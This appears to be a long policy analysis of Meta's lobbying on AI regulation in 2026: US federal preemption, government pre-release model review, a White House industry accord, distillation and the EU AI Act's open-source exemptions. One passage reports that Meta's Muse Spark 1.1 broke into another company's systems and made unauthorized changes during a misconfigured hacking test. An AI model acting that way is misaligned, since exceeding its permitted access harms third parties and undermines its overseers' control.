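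The White House sent its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026. The Decoder's *White House AI plan hands Big Tech the federal preemption* reports that the White House called on Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and replace them with a single national standard, while leaving states some powers. The national standard made the proposal more than a moratorium, though the proposal left open how demanding that standard would be for frontier developers.

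Reactions depended largely on whether people trusted Congress to write a good standard. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the proposal in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026). It thought the earlier fights had produced a consensus of "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework", and that the White House was now supplying the framework. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called the proposal "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech". Jones (2026) wrote in a Future of Life Institute statement, *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, that polls showed nobody but Big Tech liked preemption. That is an exaggeration, since the think tank liked it too, but the 99–1 vote suggests that few politicians wanted to defend a version without safeguards.

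The Decoder's title describes the proposal as something the large companies had lobbied for. The 2025 reports indicate that Meta was one of them. But most of the industry, including companies with no open models to protect, demanded a single national rule, so Meta's influence is hard to separate from everyone else's.

Even Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 and SB 315, wanted some preemption. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill would have required outside evaluators to assess frontier models and overridden some state laws, including SB 53. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Anthropic then said it would revise the wording on preemption. The episode suggests that trading state laws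 for a federal standard is difficult, because people who want strict rules will compare the standard with what the states already require.

### After the November 2026 elections

Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Once they take control in January 2027, a preemption law on the industry's terms will need the support of many Democrats.

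Democrats cannot easily pass a strict federal law on their own either. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, which leaves them four short. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. A deadlock would leave the state laws in force, which is bad for Meta. Delay in Washington did the company little harm before the moratorium failed, because no state had yet enacted a frontier law.

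By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer, all three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. Meta could therefore face a new federal regulator and still have to comply with laws in California, New York and Illinois.

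More states may join them. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, where incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI that could take over some of their work.

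## Federal review of models before release

While Congress argued over preemption, the Trump administration set up its own checks on frontier models. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their strongest models to the government before release. Meta was slower to cooperate than its American rivals, and Zuckerberg warned publicly against delays. In September he drafted a voluntary accord that leaves most of the checking to the companies.

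### The executive order of June 2

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these outside organizations together, and they get the model early partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

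The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The state laws instead use training compute, which Meta criticized in 2024 as a poor measure of danger. Testing capabilities addresses Meta's objection, but because the test is secret, developers cannot predict whether their next model will be covered. A model that is good at biology but mediocre at hacking could also fall outside the scheme.

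The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, calls the order a "minor win" for technology companies because earlier drafts had allowed the government 90 days, but adds that the companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had already delayed the order. He persuaded Trump in a single phone call in May to cancel the signing of the first version on the day of the ceremony, according to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that cites Politico.

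### Meta as the last holdout

The Commerce Department was already making testing agreements with developers through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former AI Safety Institute. On June 23 the New York Times, citing four people, reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review (Reuters, *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, 2026).

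Meta was by then the only major US developer that had not agreed to government testing of its models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the government on such testing, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to it in May (Stanciuc 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). Meta was still negotiating with the Commerce Department (Kuo 2026, *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*) and did not present the lack of an agreement as a refusal. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale 2026) seems to quote a reply by Meta's spokesperson, Francis Brennan, in its title.

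Nobody has publicly explained why Meta took longer than the others. Its newest models that June were closed, so its wish to publish weights does not explain the delay well.

On August 4, Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss the finished framework. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Meta thus accepted the government's main scheme two months after the order, but it is unclear whether Meta signed the separate agreement with CAISI.

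That same week, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes during a test of its hacking abilities. A contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. The reviews were supposed to help prevent incidents of this kind, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar ones.

The administration has not published the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that it was still secret in September. Nolan pieced together its main terms from sources and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch.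 A mixed group of administration officials then tests it in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, while the developer's employees have only limited access to it. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, also disliked the secrecy and called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime".

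### Whether a month matters

Zuckerberg publicly objected to delaying releases for government review, but not to the government seeing models early. In July he told the Wall Street Journal that 30 or 60 days might not sound like much but was "quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field, Quartz reports. In August he warned that even a month's delay could endanger the American lead.

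Meta's release schedule gives him some support. Meta released Muse Wonder 40 days after Muse Spark 1.3, so a full 30-day review would have taken up three-quarters of that time.

How much a review delays releases depends on whether the developer can keep working during it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months. Without review, it releases the fourth model after 12 months. If each review takes a month but work on the next model continues in the meantime, the fourth comes out after 13 months, and every release is a month late. If the developer has to stop until each review is over, the fourth comes out after 4 × (3 + 1) = 16 months, and the delay grows by a month with each model.

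The reported limits on employees' access matter more than the 30 days, because developers use unreleased models in their own work and losing the best one for a month could slow development of the next. The government could avoid most of this slowdown by letting the developer keep using the model under supervision, although that would weaken the protection against models that misbehave inside the company.

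Zuckerberg also measures national leadership by when a model is released, but the government can already use a model that is under review. An American company could lose customers during a month's delay, but the delay would not give China the model or take it away from American defence agencies. His argument is even weaker for open weights, since the best Chinese open models were already ahead of Meta's.

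### How a review would work for open weights

The August framework appears to cover closed models and exempt open ones. On safety grounds, it should do the reverse, because developers can correct a closed model after release but cannot withdraw an open one.

Officials may have had practical reasons for leaving open models out of the framework. The open models that worry U.S. officials most come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test. A framework that covered only American open models would have burdened Meta but not those Chinese developers. Even so, Nolan found that some open-model developers disliked being left out, because customers might come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

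A useful review of an open model would have to go further than one of a closed model. Testers would need the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model, to repeat the kind of experiment OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The order's plan for trusted partners would also suit open weights, because it could give defenders a head start before publication.

Meta could easily fit such a review into its current practice. It kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for at least nine weeks, more than twice the length of the government's review, so officials could have tested the version Meta meant to publish without delaying its release. Reviewing only the closed model would not be enough, because officials would probably test it with its safeguards on.

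A 30-day test could not fully settle the matter, because people may later find ways of fine-tuning a model that the testers did not think of. A cautious reviewer would have to leave a margin for this. The scheme is also voluntary, so Meta could publish the weights even if the review went badly. The government would then have had a useful warning and a few weeks to prepare, but the order would give it no power to stop the release.

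### The FINRA plan and the phone call

Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who cofounded Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in July. In an article, he suggested that the United States create an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. He also briefed White House officials, some of whom supported the idea.

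FINRA is a private, nonprofit organization that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The firms fund it through fees and have representatives on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and reviews changes to its rules. Supporters of an AI version hoped it could attract enough technical experts to test models properly and would set the same standards for all developers.

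Under the White House plan, the new body would test advanced models before wide release. The comparison with FINRA is weakest here, because FINRA mainly polices how firms behave. 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products. A body that examined each new model before people could use it would be closer to a drug regulator.

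Sacks preferred a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. On a podcast on August 21, he argued that the film industry's standards had kept more intrusive government rules away, and said Elon Musk supported his idea. He compared a government regulator to a motor vehicle office where AI models would have to stand in line. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, observes that the White House was only deciding how much self-regulation to allow, since the industry would run either body. The two options still differ a lot, because a FINRA-style body could make rules and punish members who break them, while a rating only informs users. Film ratings also work because cinemas can turn children away, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

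White House officials described the FINRA plan to Trump and to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-August. Trump and Zuckerberg then discussed it by phone in the week of August 17. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously, said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another anonymous source familiar with the call said that Trump had placed it, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change position but told him that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's approach to AI, which observers generally take to mean light regulation. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) combines the two accounts, saying that Zuckerberg objected to the plan without asking Trump to scrap it. Meta declined to comment.

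Both accounts may be true, because someone who dislikes a proposed regulator may also want friendly people to run it. Either request would have weakened the regulator. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) also links the call to the warning about a delay of "even a month", but 张 traces that warning to the public essay, so the warning is poor evidence of what Zuckerberg told Trump privately.

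The plan was still under discussion in early September. None of the main AI companies had publicly supported or opposed it, although Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, had written approvingly of the idea in July.

Regulatory capture was a better argument for Meta against a FINRA-style body than delay. When an industry runs its own regulator, the largest firms may write rules that suit themselves. A board with members from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have had access to information about Meta's unreleased models and could have chosen tests that open-weight models were bound to fail. In 2023, LeCun had accused the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of seeking rules in their own favor, and now a Google scientist was proposing the regulator.

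The danger is real, but it is a reason to design the body carefully, not necessarily to reject it. Congress could keep the developers' employees out of the testing, have independent scientists choose the tests, and let an agency overturn unfair rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can with FINRA's. If the second account of the call is right, Zuckerberg instead asked for regulators chosen because they favor light regulation. Choosing them that way would not protect the body from capture, and might well be a form of it.

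### The White House accord

Late in September the administration adopted a much looser accord that Zuckerberg had drafted. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between him and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to the other executives before a White House lunch on September 29. Five people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Zuckerberg was the accord's chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The evidence of influence is much stronger here than for the veto of SB 1047 or the order on state laws.

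Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, even though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

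1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of hacking and of biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

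The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that governments may eventually turn these measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

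Meta's promise of outside audits is notable because three months earlier, trade associations had asked the governor of Illinois to veto compulsory audits, arguing that credible ones did not exist. Zuckerberg has now accepted a similar audit, so Meta would find it hard to repeat that argument. The important difference is that Illinois can penalize a company that skips an audit, while nobody can penalize Meta for breaking the accord. Meta also chooses its own auditor. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can decide who sits on the board, so the fourth layer is weaker at Meta than at a company where other shareholders can outvote the chief executive.

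None of the four layers deals specifically with open weights. Meta could satisfy the accord by auditing the controls it applies before publication, and would not have to show the government the model first.

The accord also moved the debate away from a regulator with its own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to recent safety failures. Rivals policing one another might invite capture in a FINRA-style body. If so, the accord has the same fault, with no agency to correct it. Sacks welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and said it was not meant to be the only thing the industry would ever do.

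### Distillation and Chinese open models

All these schemes depend on American companies cooperating. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat several American ones on benchmarks, and some people in Washington wanted to bar Chinese open models from the American market.

The argument was partly about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. Distillation also weakens pre-release review. Even if the government tests a closed model thoroughly, a foreign developer can use its answers to train an open model that no American official has seen. The copy may lack the original's refusals, and it will lack the filters that run on the original developer's machines.

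Meta and 24 other organizations, including Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24 that defends distillation. The letter calls distillation a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. It accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but asks for targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of broad restrictions on the technique.

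The distinction is sensible because much distillation harms nobody. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger model of its own, which a ban on the technique would have made illegal. The difficult case is a company that pays for access to a closed model and trains on its answers in violation of the seller's terms. The word "unlawful" in the letter leaves open whether violating those terms counts, which is what developers of closed models most need to know. Even if the rule were clear, an American court would struggle to enforce it against a company in Beijing.

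On open models in general, the letter asks for more computing power for startups and researchers and for shared training data and testing tools, and it opposes "premature restrictions". It acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release, but responds with the argument about defenders that Zuckerberg also made two weeks later.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. The letter opposes prohibiting open weights but does not commit signatories to publishing any, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their best models closed.

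Zuckerberg separately opposed a ban on Chinese open models. According to Quartz, he said a ban was unlikely to have the intended effect and that the government should instead remove obstacles to American development. He is probably right about the effect if the purpose is to keep the models from criminals, who could keep using copies they already had or download new ones abroad. A ban would work better at reducing dependence on Chinese technology, because most American businesses would obey it.

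A law against distributing Chinese weights would also have removed some of Muse's strongest free competitors from the American market, so Zuckerberg was arguing against one of Meta's commercial interests. But he also had an interest in opposing the law. It would have given the government a legal means of restricting published models, and a later Congress could have extended it to American ones, as the ENFORCE Act might have done in 2024.

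## Open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

Unlike the voluntary White House accord, the European Union's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever it is based. The Act imposes fewer requirements on some open-source models than on closed ones. Meta's largest models benefit little or not at all from this exemption, partly because of their size and partly because Meta's licences restrict who may use them.

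### What the Act exempts

The Act distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots, from the models inside them, such as Llama. Article 2(12), quoted in Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems such as hiring software, practices that the Act prohibits, or systems with transparency duties, which include chatbots and image generators. The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception "surprisingly limited". Most products built on language models interact with users or generate content, so the exemption does not apply to them.

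A different provision matters more to Meta. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives the developer of such a model four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and show it to the authorities on request.
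2. Give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have reserved their rights.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for developers that publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. Article 54 also exempts these developers from appointing a representative in the EU. This helps a small American laboratory more than Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin.

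Developers of all open models must still have a copyright policy, provide a training summary and cooperate with the authorities. The European Commission's guidelines on these rules (2025) justify this on the grounds that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer handled copyright. These duties are awkward for Meta, which has generally kept its training data private and wanted Trump to declare that training on copyrighted work is fair use.

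### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The exemption in Article 53(2) does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold and change the threshold as technology improves.

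A developer that expects to pass the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training begins. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence. According to the guidelines, it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on safeguards it has added, which users can remove from an open model.

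Developers of models with systemic risk have all four duties described above, even if the models are open. They must also test the models against attack, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and hacking. Protecting a model from theft has little point once its weights are public, and developers can only partly reduce an open model's risks throughout its life.

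Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than it takes to remove the model's safeguards. The European Commission explains that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, a duty much like the one Meta fought in California's SB 1047.

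### How the exemption entered the law

The Commission drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt them. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no exemption for open-source software and no separate duties for general-purpose models. The Commission asked suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that used them, but only in a recital (an explanatory passage). Meta had less at stake then, almost two years before it released Llama.

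ChatGPT changed the debate, and the text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 was the strictest version of the Act towards open models. It exempted open-source "AI components" but expressly excluded foundation models, its term for large general-purpose models. A separate article required developers of foundation models, including open-source ones, to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and register the models in an EU database. Had this become law, Meta would have had roughly the same obligations for Llama as OpenAI for GPT-4.

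Meta lobbied hard that year, but the public evidence shows the scale of its requests more clearly than what it wanted for open models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors business lobbying in Brussels, used a freedom of information request to obtain a document in which Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of proposed changes to the Act. The page count does not show how many of the changes concerned open source. The group also found that 66% of meetings on the Act with members of the Parliament in 2023, and 86% of those with senior Commission officials, were with corporate interests, though these figures cover all businesses, not just Meta.

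According to Reuters, Meta executives also signed an open letter that summer. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes it as a letter from 150 European companies claiming that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". The letter objected to heavy rules on foundation models in general, not only open ones.

The French developer Mistral ran its own campaign, opening a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer with Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of its EU relations. O had also helped to start the open letter, and Social Europe credits him with a key role in persuading the French government to oppose rules on foundation models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in November that the law should regulate products, not models, which was also LeCun's position at Meta. Mistral published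 open weights at the time, but its proposal would have exempted closed models too, and in February 2024 it released its strongest model as a closed one.

Hugging Face, GitHub and several non-profit groups, including EleutherAI and Creative Commons, made narrower requests in a joint paper of July 2023. They supported the Act's general aims and did not ask lawmakers to drop the rules on foundation models. They wanted the law to make clear that sharing open-source components in a public repository does not create legal duties, and requirements for foundation models to be proportionate and take account of open development.

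In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blames this on intense lobbying by the largest technology companies. It says the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had travelled to Europe to meet leaders, but does not name Zuckerberg among them. The evidence about Mistral in France is more specific because it concerns an identified person with access to the president.

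The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after about 36 hours of talks. It kept binding duties but divided models into two classes and eased the duties on open models below systemic risk, which the Parliament had refused to do. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the deal severely weakened most of the obligations and moved important protections into a voluntary code. That is fair relative to the Parliament's text, but the final Act was stricter on Meta than the 2021 proposal because it imposed duties for every general-purpose model Meta published.

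Of these requests, the one from Hugging Face and the non-profits looks most like Article 53(2). This does not prove that they caused the provision, and Meta may have asked for something similar in its 134 pages. But the provision mostly helps small open models, and a company that publishes very large ones still has nearly all the duties of its closed competitors.

### Llama and Muse under the 2025 guidelines

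The Act does not specify exactly which licences count as free and open-source, but the Commission's guidelines of July 18, 2025 set strict criteria. Everyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The licence may require credit to the developer, and it may forbid particularly dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate. It does not qualify if it allows only research, requires separate commercial licences for particular uses, or restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users.

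The last condition rules out Llama. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission from Meta. This requirement applied to only a few of Meta's largest competitors, but the guidelines make no exception for restrictions that affect few companies. The largest model also used nearly four times the threshold amount of training compute, so it would not qualify for the exemption under any licence.

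| Model | Training compute | Main licence restriction | Relief under Article 53(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | About 3.8 × 10^25 | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | None |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | About 6 × 10^24 | Same | None, because of the licence |
| Muse Glimmer | Probably below 10^25 | None of importance (Apache 2.0) | Probably yes |
| Muse Spark Open | Not public | Separate licence above $20 million in monthly revenue | Almost certainly none, because of the licence |

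Meta has until August 2, 2027 to bring Llama 3.1 into compliance, the deadline for models on the market before August 2025. It could also argue that the largest version no longer poses systemic risk, because the European Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level and a model from 2024 is now far behind the best. If Meta won that argument, it would avoid the extra duties, but the model would still not qualify for the open-source exemptions because of its licence.

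Later Llama licences were further from the standard. Meta's licences for the multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Under the guidelines, a developer does not become the provider in Europe if it clearly excludes the model from the European market, including from products that others build with it. Meta's licences probably did not go that far, because they allowed Europeans to use such products.

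Muse Glimmer is the clearest beneficiary. By the usual estimate, Meta would have had to train a model with 30 billion weights on about 56 trillion tokens of text to exceed 10^25 operations. Glimmer is also distilled from a larger model, and the guidelines count the compute a developer spends generating private training data with the larger model, but not the compute spent training it. A developer can therefore transfer some of a systemic-risk model's abilities to a small model that stays below the threshold, although the Commission could still designate the small model if it proved dangerous enough.

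Muse Spark Open would pass the systemic-risk threshold if it were trained on about 40 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a model of its class. Its licence disqualifies it from the open-source exemptions either way. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that publishing the weights of Muse Wonder would determine Meta's obligations under the Act. This is true only if Muse Wonder is not classified as a systemic-risk model, which is unlikely because it is Meta's most capable model. The Act gives Meta no reason to prefer open release for systemic-risk models.

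### Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice

The code of practice is a voluntary document that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, and eight days later Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) gives his two reasons, that the code brought "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went far beyond what the Act requires. He also said the code would slow AI development in Europe and hurt European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

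Kaplan's post did not name the measures he meant or mention open models. He had a point about scope. For instance, the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, while the code generally also calls for evaluation by independent outside evaluators. A voluntary code can reasonably be more detailed than the law it explains, but a company that signs it takes on those details. Meta accepted outside evaluation of its safety controls 14 months later, in the accord that Zuckerberg drafted for the White House.

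Meta's complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because refusing to sign the code leaves the company with more uncertainty. Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed, but must show in some other way that it meets them. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code and explain any gaps. They also say that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta also gives up a possible argument for a lower fine, since the Commission can take a signatory's commitments into account when setting fines.

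OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral signed even though it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act.

The refusal had few practical consequences for the first year because the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2, 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Based on Meta's 2024 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $4.9 billion. The Commission can also order a recall, but this would not reach downloaded copies of an open model.

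The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the Office follows its own guidelines, Meta can expect more of these requests than its rivals.

### The campaign to delay the Act

Meta had begun asking for changes soon after the Act came into force in August 2024. The following month it joined Ericsson, Spotify and others in an open letter against "inconsistent regulatory decision making" on AI. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* notes that the letter focused on open-source and multimodal models, and that Meta was the only major AI company to sign. The letter's most specific complaint was about data protection, because European regulators had questioned the use of Europeans' posts to train models.

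On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would simplify several digital laws and postpone parts of the AI Act. Meta thought it much too modest. Meta's *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), a list of amendments that Estonia's justice ministry registered that December, asked for the following changes to the Act:

- a pause for the whole Act, including the rules on general-purpose models, where the Commission had proposed to delay mainly the high-risk rules
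- no fines for developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2028, two years later than planned
- a delay of the transparency rules until February 2028
- a legal duty for regulators to promote innovation and growth, with yearly reports on how they had done so

Meta also opposed lower penalties for medium-sized companies, arguing that a system's risk does not depend on its maker's size. It supported giving the AI Office more central control, which would spare the company from dealing with many national regulators.

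The summary of these requests does not mention open source. Meta prioritised a delay for both open and closed models, which would have covered Muse Spark, the closed model it released four months later. It could instead have asked the Commission to accept the Llama licence or raise the 10^25 threshold, either of which would have directly helped its open models.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) told the Commission in a 44-page submission that regulation was a primary cause of Europe's digital decline, and asked it to halt new digital laws until it had reviewed the existing ones. As evidence, Meta cited its AI assistant, which it launched in the EU in March 2025 after a delay of nearly 18 months and with fewer features. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and Meta's own account attributes its dispute over training data to privacy regulators. The delay is therefore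 weak evidence of the AI Act's effects.

Meta lost on the main point. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the final package postponed some high-risk rules to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026, the same day new transparency rules took effect. The package did not change the open-source relief or the threshold in Articles 51 and 53.

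Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies. It finds the companies' influence throughout and says that the Trump administration and the European far right helped them. The companies probably did have influence, but Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European firms had also asked for a pause, and the Commission could less easily dismiss them as foreign lobbyists. The EU refused the request that would have helped Meta's models most, a pause in the rules for general-purpose models.

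## The AI Alliance, the American Edge Project and the argument from China

Meta has also taken part in political debate without using its own name through groups other than trade associations. In December 2023 it launched the AI Alliance, a coalition of like-minded organizations, with IBM. In 2020 and 2021 it supplied nearly all the money of the American Edge Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against regulating American technology companies. The Alliance relies on its members' reputations, while American Edge reaches people mostly through paid advertising. Both have warned that regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI, and American Edge adds that China would take it.

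### The AI Alliance's members and policy work

The Alliance began on December 5, 2023 with more than 50 founding members. According to the AI Alliance, they included the chip makers AMD and Intel, the software companies Oracle and Red Hat (which IBM owns), Hugging Face, the physics laboratory CERN, Yale, the University of California, Berkeley, and two US government agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Constellation Research's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance* (2023) noted that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia did not join at the start.

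In its launch announcement, the AI Alliance promised working groups run by its members, a governing board, and a technical committee to oversee projects. A skeptic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023) thought the launch was "more of an attention-seeking headline than anything concrete". Fortune (2023) reported the same day that critics had come to regard "open" as a marketing word, a complaint that fits Llama's restrictive licence. How much Meta or IBM has paid toward the Alliance is not public.

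The Alliance also does technical work, for example on how to evaluate generative AI, but this overlaps with its political work. More than 200 people came to its Open Source AI Demo Night in San Francisco, where entrepreneurs showed what they had built with open models. The AI Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* lists the event as a project of its policy advocates. The working group has also commented on NTIA's inquiry into open weights and NIST's draft guidance about misuse, and has worked on a reply to Japan's competition authority.

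The Alliance first publicly objected to SB 1047 in May 2024, about a month before Meta wrote to Wiener. When it later called for a veto, it made much the same case as Sherman's letter and added that the bill would make people rely more on proprietary systems. In June 2025 the Alliance opposed New York's RAISE Act on similar grounds. It is not known to have commented on California's SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315. Unlike those two laws, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could have barred a developer from releasing a model, so the Alliance seems to have saved its objections for the bills that most threatened open weights.

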